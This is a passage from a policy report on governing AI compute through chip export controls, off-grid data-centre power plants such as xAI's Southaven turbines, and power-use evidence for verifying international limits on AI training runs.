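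The United States has meanwhile allowed some chip sales to China. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) capped licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. One argument for such sales was that they would keep Chinese companies dependent on American designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found little sign that this was working, because China's push to make its own chips continued.

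### What extra power can and cannot replace

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together and supplying more power, as Tom's Hardware describes. A simple formula shows how far this can go:

**Computing speed = the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (power × operations per joule)**

Power here means the power that reaches the computers. A developer's computing capacity is limited by whichever is scarcer, its chips or the power to run them.

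SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72-chip rack mentioned earlier. Aigazine reports the resulting ratios: the Huawei system uses over four times the power and 2.5 times the energy per unit of computation. The approximate figures behind them, for 16-bit arithmetic, are these:

| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Huawei ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
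| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Full speed per chip (operations per second) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 0.78 × 10^15 | 0.31 |
| Full speed of the system | 1.8 × 10^17 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.7 |
| Power | 145 kW | 600 kW | 4.1 |
| Operations per joule | 1.2 × 10^12 | 0.5 × 10^12 | 0.4 |

The Huawei system is therefore faster than the Nvidia one, even though each of its chips is less than a third as fast. To match the 130 MW Virginia site and its 65,000 GB200 chips, a Chinese developer would need about 208,000 Huawei chips and 325 MW. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would still take 18 days, but it would use 140 GWh instead of 56. This assumes both clusters achieve the same share of their full speed. In practice, a run on three times as many chips has more parts that can fail and more data to move between chips.

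Even at half price, the electricity for that run would cost 25% more than the Nvidia site's at full price. But Chinese companies could not freely buy the GB200. Their usual alternative was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls. According to TechChannel News, Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more power than the H20. If that holds for the same amount of work, a company using Chinese chips with half-price electricity would have a power bill 25% to 35% lower than with the H20 at full price.

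However, power cannot replace missing chips. A company with only 100,000 of the Huawei chips could use about 156 MW, and more power would add no computation. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. On that estimate, matching one 130 MW American site would have taken more than a year's output. Some outside estimates of Huawei's output were several times higher, and production has probably grown since, but the worldwide memory shortage affects Chinese chips too.

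The think tank CSIS, in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term and was at least one to two generations behind. That judgement dates from the Biden administration's last export rule, and both companies have had time to improve since. If the gap in energy per operation doubled to a factor of five, matching the same site would take 650 MW. Cheap power therefore weakens controls on the quality of China's chips much more than controls on the quantity it can make. American restrictions on chipmaking machines limit that quantity, and cheap power cannot offset them.

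### The Abu Dhabi campus

American developers often have the opposite problem. They can buy the best chips but cannot always get the power to run them. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in. One option is to build data centres abroad, and the largest such plan is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5 GW campus, beginning with a 1 GW data centre. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate the first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE.

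Little of the planned capacity at the UAE-US AI campus exists yet. In October G42 still expected the first 200 MW, 4% of the total, to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Builders have since finished the two buildings that will provide it, and the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test equipment before it goes into service (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

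The UAE's spare power has limits too. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the full campus could need as much as a quarter of the power the country now uses. The UAE would have to build most of that supply. Its advantage is that one government can approve the site, the power plants and the lines together, whereas in the United States FERC and the states divide authority.

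At the Virginia site's revenue per megawatt, a 1 GW site would earn about $13.5 billion a year before running costs. If Abu Dhabi could connect it two years sooner than Virginia, the developer would gain about $27 billion in early revenue, enough to justify considerable expense and political risk.

When a data centre is built in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia, the Emirati authorities can set conditions on its grid connection and curtail its power. Virginia's state commission and American grid operators have no such powers there. The US government keeps authority over the chips and the American companies that operate them. Under current law, each chip delivery needs a licence. The export clause of S. 4214 would stop deliveries until the UAE passed comparable laws.

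In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company. At about 2,000 watts each, the GB200 figure used earlier, 35,000 chips need 70 MW. G42's chips would fill about a third of the first two buildings and 1.4% of the full campus, which could hold about 2.5 million. Separate licences cover American companies in the UAE, such as Microsoft. Even so, the campus cannot get close to its planned size without many more American approvals, however much power the UAE supplies.

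The Commerce Department made the exports to G42 and Humain conditional on security and reporting requirements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres and offer American-managed cloud services. The governments do not appear to have published the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell who checks the customers, how often inspectors count the chips, or what happens after a breach.

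A chip licence gives the US government the most leverage before delivery. Afterwards, the government cannot take the chips back or cut their power without Emirati help, but it can still refuse the next shipment. This threat matters because a site that keeps old chips soon falls behind on computation per watt. Electricity readings could also help enforce the licence. If G42 had permission for 35,000 chips and its halls drew 150 MW instead of about 70, an official would have good reason to ask what else was running. But the official would need the Emirati utility or the operator to provide the readings.

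### The rule on renting advanced chips

Counting chips does not show who uses them. For years, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could rent the same chip in another country, such as Malaysia or Japan, and use it remotely. This was possible because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined "export" narrowly. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules.

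On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Ownership rules did not close this gap, however, because a Malaysian company could own the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that giant Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing for China's leading AI companies. Parekh adds that the US government had largely chosen this system, and for good reasons.

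The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, gives its purpose as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipments. The rule regulates the supply of chips according to their eventual use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how this works:

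- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- The duty also applies when someone later resells the chips or changes their use, even if that person took no part in the original sale.
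- Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. They need roughly 1 MW. The vendor Introl gives two examples of earlier rentals in *Remote Access Security Act*. If the rented Blackwell chips performed like those in the GB200, both rentals were far above the new threshold:

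| Chips available to the customer | Processing performance | Multiple of the threshold | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 1 MW |
| INF Tech: 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia | 92 million | 8 | 5 MW |
| Tencent: 15,000 Blackwell chips through the Japanese provider Datasection | 600 million | 50 | 30 MW |

Neither rental would have reached the 75 MW at which many American grid rules begin. At the Abu Dhabi campus, a customer could cross the threshold of about 750 H100s with 0.5% of the first phase's power. The provider's billing records could reveal such a customer, but an electricity meter could not. The threshold is also low enough to matter for training, since a run of 10^25 FLOP on 750 H100s at 40% utilisation would take nearly 13 months, or about half as long with 8-bit arithmetic.

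A customer might still rent just under the limit from ten unconnected providers. Together they would supply 7,500 H100s, enough to finish the same run in 39 days if the developer could coordinate them over the internet. Whether this would make the data centres "linked" is unclear. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as ones that share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole, which seems to describe one operator's network better than capacity a customer rents from several. The knowledge requirement is another weakness, because a front company can hide its Chinese parent from an honest supplier.

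The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if suppliers file reports. These must be monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A second exemption covers recommendation systems for online shops and social media. These systems use the same chips as AI training, so someone will have to check what the customer runs on them.

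The new rule added a control on renting chips, but it also formally ended most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The provisions it ended included an export classification for model weights. The lack of that control matters more as computing moves abroad, because a company that runs its model in Abu Dhabi must keep a copy of the weights there.

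Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, within the first two weeks, Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold. These are signs of caution, but the more important test will come after the February deadline. For chips already installed, the penalty is losing access to future chips, which will worry a growing cloud company more than a business that plans to close when its current chips wear out.

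Nanos and colleagues also identify a gap inside the United States, where Chinese companies may still build data centres and use them from abroad. Oversight of power supply could help officials identify these projects. A company that built in Texas would need a power connection or a permit for its own plant, and Governor Abbott's audit asked each project about its ownership and controlling interests. Officials could pass such answers to BIS if the law allowed it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by treating some remote access as an export.

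### Whether slow grid connections undermine chip policy

Advocates of faster grid construction say that the United States is wasting its lead in chips. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) calls cheap and abundant power one of China's few advantages in AI infrastructure, and says that the United States lacks enough electricity for its expected data centres. Chips can't be used until there is power to run them. On the figures above, 1 GW of GB200 systems does as much work as 2.5 GW of Huawei systems, so delaying an American gigawatt by a year loses as much computation as 2.5 GW of Huawei systems would do in that year.

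Delays at American sites also put pressure on the licensing system. Each campus that moves abroad adds a site for BIS to watch, and the companies waiting for chips lobby for quick approval. The administration wants to promote exports as well as restrict them. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that the administration planned to name Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others "national champions", which could receive faster decisions on chip licences. If American sites were ready sooner, officials could refuse a doubtful foreign project without leaving an American developer short of computing power.

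The opposing case is that China's AI companies are limited by a shortage of chips, and a delayed substation in Virginia does not help Huawei make more. A delay at one American site does not necessarily leave chips idle either, because Nvidia can sell them to another developer that has power. As long as chips are scarce worldwide, slow connections mainly affect which company gets them and where it installs them. Supporters of exports add that a campus in Abu Dhabi built with American chips keeps an ally from turning to Chinese suppliers.

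The Malaysian data centres support this side of the argument. Chinese companies rented chips there because they could not lawfully buy them, and would have done so even if American developers could have connected to the grid immediately. Slow American grid connections explain much more of the demand in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are among the intended users. But part of that demand comes from the UAE's ambition to sell AI services, which faster connections in the United States would not remove.

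Faster grid connections in the United States would therefore reduce the need for some foreign campuses, but they would do little to stop smuggling or disguised rentals. The case for faster connections would be stronger if chip production outpaced the supply of powered buildings, because more American chips would then sit unused or go abroad. It would also be stronger if Chinese factories overcame their production limits, because China's spare electricity would then become an advantage. American officials would need to track both the number of unplugged chips at home and Huawei's output to know how urgent the problem is.

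## Data centres that build their own power plants

A developer that can't wait for an American grid connection can install gas turbines on or near its site, instead of building abroad, and start running its chips without power from the local utility. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, did this in Memphis, Tennessee, and then in Southaven, Mississippi. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is doing the same in Texas. A data centre that never joins the grid needs no interconnection study, and no utility can curtail its power. It still depends on other permits and suppliers, and xAI's most serious legal trouble over its turbines has come from air-pollution law.

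### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's first Memphis data centre ran on portable generators while builders finished a 150 MW substation, according to Tom's Hardware. A local rule let generators run for up to 364 days without a permit, and the site eventually had 35 turbines, as TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* reports.

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre, just across the state line in Southaven. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no air permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). A legal complaint filed that April listed at least 27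 turbines, which together could generate at least 495 MW, nearly four times the demand of the Virginia site.

The dispute is about whether a turbine on a trailer counts as a power plant or a mobile machine. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major stationary source of pollution, and the permit normally requires the best available pollution controls. Mobile machines, such as construction equipment, must meet emission standards but don't need that permit, so the exemption can save an AI developer months.

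The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has sent mixed signals about whether portable turbines need a permit. In a January 2026 rule, quoted in a letter published by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, the EPA said it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. In February, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented thermal images of Southaven turbines still running. But the law firm Clark Hill points out that the EPA's notice also raised the possibility of treating turbines as "nonroad engines", the category for mobile machines, which would exempt them from the permit. On 31 March, the EPA's air chief confirmed that the agency was considering such a policy for large generators at data centres, according to *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet* (Collins and Boudreau,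 2026).

The civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI in April, asking a federal court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties. Its lawyers at the environmental group Earthjustice say in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from homes. In June the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. According to the Mississippi Free Press, it argued that the NAACP was threatening national security "by seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations.

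On 19 October the court refused to let the department end the case. By 24 October the department had filed its own claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has the power to end the case, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She reasoned that the court was not bound by the view of the state regulator, which had told xAI that it needed no permits, and that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

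The ruling let the case continue without ordering any turbine to stop. Meanwhile, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, by the journalist Illan Ireland (2026), reports that the board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November. If permanent turbines replace the unpermitted temporary ones before the case ends, an order against the temporary ones may have little effect on the data centre.

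Fines alone are unlikely to stop a developer. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, xAI would owe up to about $3.4 million a day. At the rental price used earlier, chips drawing 495 MW would earn about $18 million a day. An order to switch off the turbines would hurt xAI far more, but the Justice Department has shown that it would oppose one. The case is about smog, so the outcome will not depend on which models the site trains.

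### SpaceX's plant in the Rio Grande valley

The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) describes SpaceX's application of 8 September 2026 to run 35 gas turbines near the Port of Brownsville, in the far south of Texas. The turbines are rated at 748 MW in total, and eight larger ones totalling 708 MW would later replace them. SpaceX applied under a standard permit, whose conditions the state has written in advance, so officials do not review each case from scratch. The fee was $900, while Texas charges $100,000 to begin a grid study.

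SpaceX capped the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions 1.14 tons below the threshold at which federal law would treat it as a major source, so worn pollution controls or a few extra hours of running could take the plant over that threshold.

The company gave its main industry code as data processing but did not mention a data centre. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) identifies the site as a new data centre campus. Thomas's firm, Cleanview, found from satellite images that SpaceX had begun installing the turbines before it had a permit. Texas issued the permit in mid-November, about ten weeks after the application, as its pause on environmental permits ended. By contrast, even before the pause, ERCOT's first group of large grid customers were not due to have a transmission plan until autumn 2027.

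The 748 MW plant could supply a data centre of about 440 to 575 MW while keeping the spare capacity that the IEA considers necessary. Using H100s at the Virginia site's efficiency, a data centre of that size could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week. If its operator never requests a grid connection, the site will not appear in ERCOT's queue.

### How much on-site power developers plan, and what it costs

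Texas has permitted 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centres, according to Thomas, equal to more than a quarter of the state's operating gas capacity. Only about 3 GW is running or under construction. Another 38 applications are pending, and Thomas expects Texas to approve 6 to 10 GW more before its new governor takes office in January. These figures probably overstate what developers will build, as ERCOT's queue does, because a permit costs little compared with a power plant.

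GE Vernova is reportedly sold out of turbines beyond 2030, and the shortage has led developers to buy smaller machines. SpaceX's 35 temporary turbines come from three manufacturers, which suggests that it took whatever was available. At a campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, the power supplier VoltaGrid has a permit for 210 gas engines with a combined capacity of 709 MW. It has applied to install 620 engines instead, with a combined capacity of 2.6 GW, or about 4 MW each.

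Power from small turbines usually costs more than grid power. IFP's figures imply a grid price of about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A small turbine burns roughly 10,000 British thermal units (BTU) of gas per kilowatt-hour, so at an assumed gas price of $4 per million BTU, fuel alone costs 4 cents. The developer must also pay for turbines, spares and maintenance. If the total came to 10 cents, the 130 MW Virginia site would pay an extra $57 million a year, as much as its chips would earn in 12 days. A developer that could start a month earlier by using its own turbines would easily recover the first year's extra cost.

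### What still limits a site without a grid connection

A data centre that leaves the grid still needs at least six things that somebody else controls.

| What the site needs | Who controls it | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air permit | State regulators, under federal and state law | Refuse it, limit emissions or impose fines; a court can order turbines off | Turbines may run for months before a ruling |
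| Gas | The pipeline company and its regulator | Delay a new pipeline or close a valve | The site may have backup fuel |
| Turbines or engines | A few manufacturers | Decide who gets them first | Little influence after delivery |
| Land | Mostly cities and counties | Refuse planning approval | Texas counties have almost no zoning powers |
| Water | State and local authorities | Refuse a permit or impose fines | Some cooling systems use little water |
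| Chips | Nvidia and a few other suppliers | Decide who gets them first | Export licences do not cover sales to an American company at home |

Waiting for air permits can leave a large part of a campus without power. South of Dallas, Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic with a planned 1.6 GW gas plant and no connection to any utility. According to Thomas, its only air permit covers about 490 MW. Nexus has applied for a second permit, and until Texas grants it, most of the planned computing capacity will have no approved source of power.

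Air permits are becoming a weaker control. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to clarify that developers may build the non-emitting parts of a project before they have a major air permit, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Hands Over AI Data Center Regulation to States and Communities*. Officials may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent billions of dollars on the buildings. The EPA also plans to let states decide whether the public can comment on some permits, according to Rives's *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (2026). Texas already lets data centres start hundreds of new pollution sources without public notice or environmental review, according to The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026).

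Mississippi also alleges that the company started building data centre facilities in Southaven without the necessary water permits. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that the company told investors to expect a fine of up to $6.1 million, which equals about eight hours of the chip revenue estimated above.

In an emergency, the gas pipeline would matter most, because closing its valve would stop an off-grid site's turbines within minutes. A plant running at 748 MW burns about 7 million cubic feet of gas an hour, far too much to store cheaply on site. A grid-connected site with two days of diesel could keep running much longer after losing grid power. An off-grid site could also store diesel, but a 500 MW data centre would need about 135,000 litres an hour. Leaving the grid therefore makes the developer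 dependent on the gas network instead. Cutting off gas would face a similar legal obstacle to cutting off electricity, because the law under which FERC regulates interstate gas pipelines also forbids undue discrimination between customers.

### The side effect of bring-your-own-generation rules

Rules that make data centres bring their own generation, such as Ireland's, protect other customers from blackouts and from paying for power plants that a data centre may later abandon. But, as the Irish case showed, they also weaken the threat of disconnection, which is the government's strongest means of making a data centre comply. If disconnected, a 130 MW site with two days of diesel must soon comply or shut down, but if it has a 200 MW gas plant and a pipeline, it can keep training indefinitely.

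Regulators could avoid much of this conflict by deciding where the new plant goes. If the developer pays for a plant elsewhere on the grid, other customers still get the extra supply, and the data centre still depends on the utility's wires. But the power may need new transmission lines, and a shortage of those is one reason developers build on site. Alternatively, a regulator could allow an on-site plant but require it to connect to the grid and let the grid operator disconnect its generators from the data centre. The developer would lose some independence but could still open the data centre early.

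Isolated plants also can't help other customers by sending power to the grid during a heatwave, yet their owners compete with utilities for turbines and gas. The plants may make climate targets harder to meet too. Baddour (2026), in *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects*, reports that a handful of the largest projects would emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year.

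Federal policy now gives developers another reason to stay off the grid. In July 2026 the EPA declared that "islanded" plants, which sell no power to the grid, fall outside its acid rain programme (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA excuses data centers from acid rain regs*). Gas contains little sulphur, so the exemption may have little effect on acid rain. But plants in the programme send the EPA hourly readings of their fuel use and output, which it publishes. Without those readings, outsiders lose a good way to tell when an off-grid AI site is running at full power.

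### Adding disclosure and interruption duties

Disclosure would be the easier duty to add. A state could add questions about owners, computing customers and frontier training, taken from the energy governance plan described earlier, to its air-permit application. Air regulators already have a reason to ask about training, because it can affect how turbines run, and many turbines pollute more when their output is low or changes quickly. As with ERCOT, that reason would hardly justify asking about a model's dangers, so the legislature would probably have to authorise those questions.

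Congress could also extend the EIA's surveys. The agency's annual census of power plants has traditionally covered only grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more, so it omits the power plants at AI sites with no grid connection.

Requiring a data centre with its own power plant to shut down on request would take a new law. A utility can curtail a customer because the customer is connected to its grid, and a company that generates only for itself is usually not a utility under state law. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA act quickly against pollution that poses an imminent and substantial danger to health, but that authority doesn't cover the danger from an AI model. The emergency law outlined earlier would have to bind the plant's owner, the data centre's operator and, in case the owner refuses, the pipeline company.

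Refusing a data centre a later approval, such as a grid connection, could work better than fining it, because many developers want on-site power only until the grid can supply them. xAI's first Memphis site, for example, was waiting for a substation. A state could require every data centre that asks for a grid connection, even just for backup, to accept disclosure and shutdown rules covering all its power sources.

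That condition would not affect Anthropic's campus near Dallas, which is planned without a utility connection, so the state would have to attach the duties to the campus's air permit. State rules could also fail to cover a power plant across the state border. Tennessee could regulate the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, but Mississippi issues the permits for its power plant in Southaven. The two states would have to cooperate, or Congress would have to set one rule for both.

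## Power use as evidence in an international AI agreement

Tennessee and Mississippi can at least ask each other for records about a data centre and its power plant, but two rival governments that agreed to limit AI training would each want proof that did not depend on the other's word. No binding international limit on training exists yet, but researchers have drafted several, and most of the drafts use electricity as evidence. Power use might reveal an undeclared data centre or show what a declared one is doing. These two uses raise separate problems and rest on different evidence.

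### Looking for undeclared data centres

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) contains an early version of the idea, listing energy monitoring among ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. A government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage, or use devices that measure activity on the grid. Wasil and colleagues expected that inspectors could convert a reasonably accurate energy total into a rough estimate of the FLOP used, but warned that coarse measurements might reveal only large violations.

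Economists compare China's reported growth with its energy use to see whether the growth figures look exaggerated, which is a precedent for using power data as evidence in an AI agreement. That comparison can show that a national total is wrong, but treaty inspectors need to locate specific sites. A hidden site drawing 10 MW all year would use about 88 GWh, less than one part in 100,000 of China's electricity.

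Scher and Thiergart's case for tracking chips, described earlier, rests partly on doubts about power use as evidence. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to reveal a secret site. They also cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 MW, which is already enough power to host such a cluster.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements and ask how small a hidden site can be before each detection method stops working. Five of the proposals include power monitoring, six include satellites, and seven include on-site inspectors.

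Satellites can identify large AI data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Its building may cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

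Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. The figure comes from a single open-source project, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten rate three methods of detection as follows, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site:

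| Method | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power monitoring | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |

If the owner is actively hiding the site, all three work only partly at 100,000 chips and fail at the smaller sizes.

Power monitoring is weaker than satellites at 10 MW because many factories also draw that much. At 100 kW, a site looks like any mid-sized commercial customer, of which the United States alone has millions. Power monitoring also depends on who supplies the readings. Wasil and colleagues class it as something a country can do alone, but Koopmanschap and Barten list the utility's cooperation as a requirement. Where the suspected government owns the grid, it would be supplying the evidence about itself. The two countries could install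 meters jointly, but only at sites the inspectors already knew about. A data centre with its own power plant may have no utility meter.

Whether 10 MW is small enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals cap the computation in one training run. The table shows how many H100s a violator would need to reach each cap in 90 days, assuming the Virginia site's efficiency.

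| Limit on one run | Proposed by | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and other colleagues, in a 2025 draft treaty | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 320,000 | 420 MW |

Satellites could help enforce the highest limit but would miss a site big enough to break either of the two lower limits. Starting with a high limit would solve this only temporarily. Because of the improvements in algorithms described earlier, a treaty meant to prevent models above a certain capability would have to keep lowering its limit, and smaller and smaller sites could break it.

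### What public researchers have found

The research organisation Epoch AI has made the most detailed public attempt to locate AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it had identified the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gives the same percentage for 13 large American sites, but uses a smaller world total, equivalent to about 15 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, by September 2026 the count covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

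That improvement is weak evidence of how easily anyone could find a secret site. Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then studies each site through satellite images and permits, according to its *Methodology*. Almost all of these companies were advertising their data centres. Much of the missing 56% may be in ordinary buildings that nobody has looked for yet, so it isn't necessarily hidden.

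Researchers who know a site's location can estimate its power and computing capacity from outside, even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The estimate combines images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about Huawei's chips.

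The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests the same approach on two large sites. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, were complete. A satellite image from earlier that month shows the foundations still unfinished, and the steel appears to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images show that inspectors should not accept construction announcements without checking them.

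The other site is xAI's first Memphis data centre. The local utility had said that one substation there would supply 150 MW. A newer substation was similar in size, so the study inferred that it would supply about the same, and the utility's figures confirmed this. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW, and an error that large could hide a second training cluster.

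The Federation of American Scientists finds that satellite images work well for following construction, but poorly for finding data centres from scratch or tracking what happens after they open. It concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, far above the size that matters for the stricter treaty limits. Power readings could provide some of the missing information once a site is open. Epoch AI's *Data centers* says that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of a site's capacity, so a building's size and cooling equipment indicate how much power it could use rather than its actual consumption.

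Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If these were H100s in a single cluster, they would need 1.3 gigawatts, ten times the power of the Virginia site. A cluster that size would be hard to hide, so the more realistic worry is that someone would split the chips among many sites.

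### Training spread over many sites

Several data centres can train one model together. In a common arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. The sites then exchange their changes to the weights, combine them and continue training from the same updated weights. Google trains its Gemini models across several data centres joined by its own fast network. Newer methods exchange changes less often, so they can work over slower connections.

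Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. They suggest that a government determined to break an agreement could afford this even if it cost 30% more than training at one site. They expect distributed training to become practical at this scale, although most of the research they cited in 2024 had tested it on small models.

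Splitting the run across 20 sites does carry a risk for the violator, because inspectors need to find only one of them. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If each had a 2% chance, the figure would be 33%. The chances would not be independent in practice, since a government that had learned to hide one site could hide the others in the same way. Even so, 20 sites need more builders, electricians and guards than one, and any of these workers might disclose a site.

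Dividing the work among sites also doesn't reduce the number of chips needed. Someone still has to obtain 100,000 of them without appearing in any records, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips much less sensitive to the size of hidden sites. If that tracking worked perfectly from the day an agreement began, inspectors would only have to search for chips made earlier.

### What a power signal shows about a declared site

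At a declared data centre, inspectors know the address and can install their own meters. They may then look for the swings in demand, described earlier, that large training runs tend to produce. In each step of training, every chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they wait for data. Because they do this at the same time, the whole building's demand rises and falls. It also drops when all the chips pause to save a copy of the model.

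Serving users is different, because requests arrive at different times and the chips handle them separately. Suppose the power draw of each of 100,000 chips varies by 50%. If the chips vary independently, most of the rises and falls cancel out and the total varies by about 0.2% (50% divided by the square root of 100,000). If they vary together, the total varies by the full 50%, or 65 MW at the Virginia site.

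Many billing meters record only an average for each quarter of an hour, which would hide the power swings from AI training, so inspectors would need much faster readings. Even a clear pattern of swings could come from a large scientific simulation instead. Grid operators also want data centres to smooth out these swings to protect the grid, and an energy rule that achieved this would leave inspectors with less evidence.

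### Recognising training from the chips' own readings

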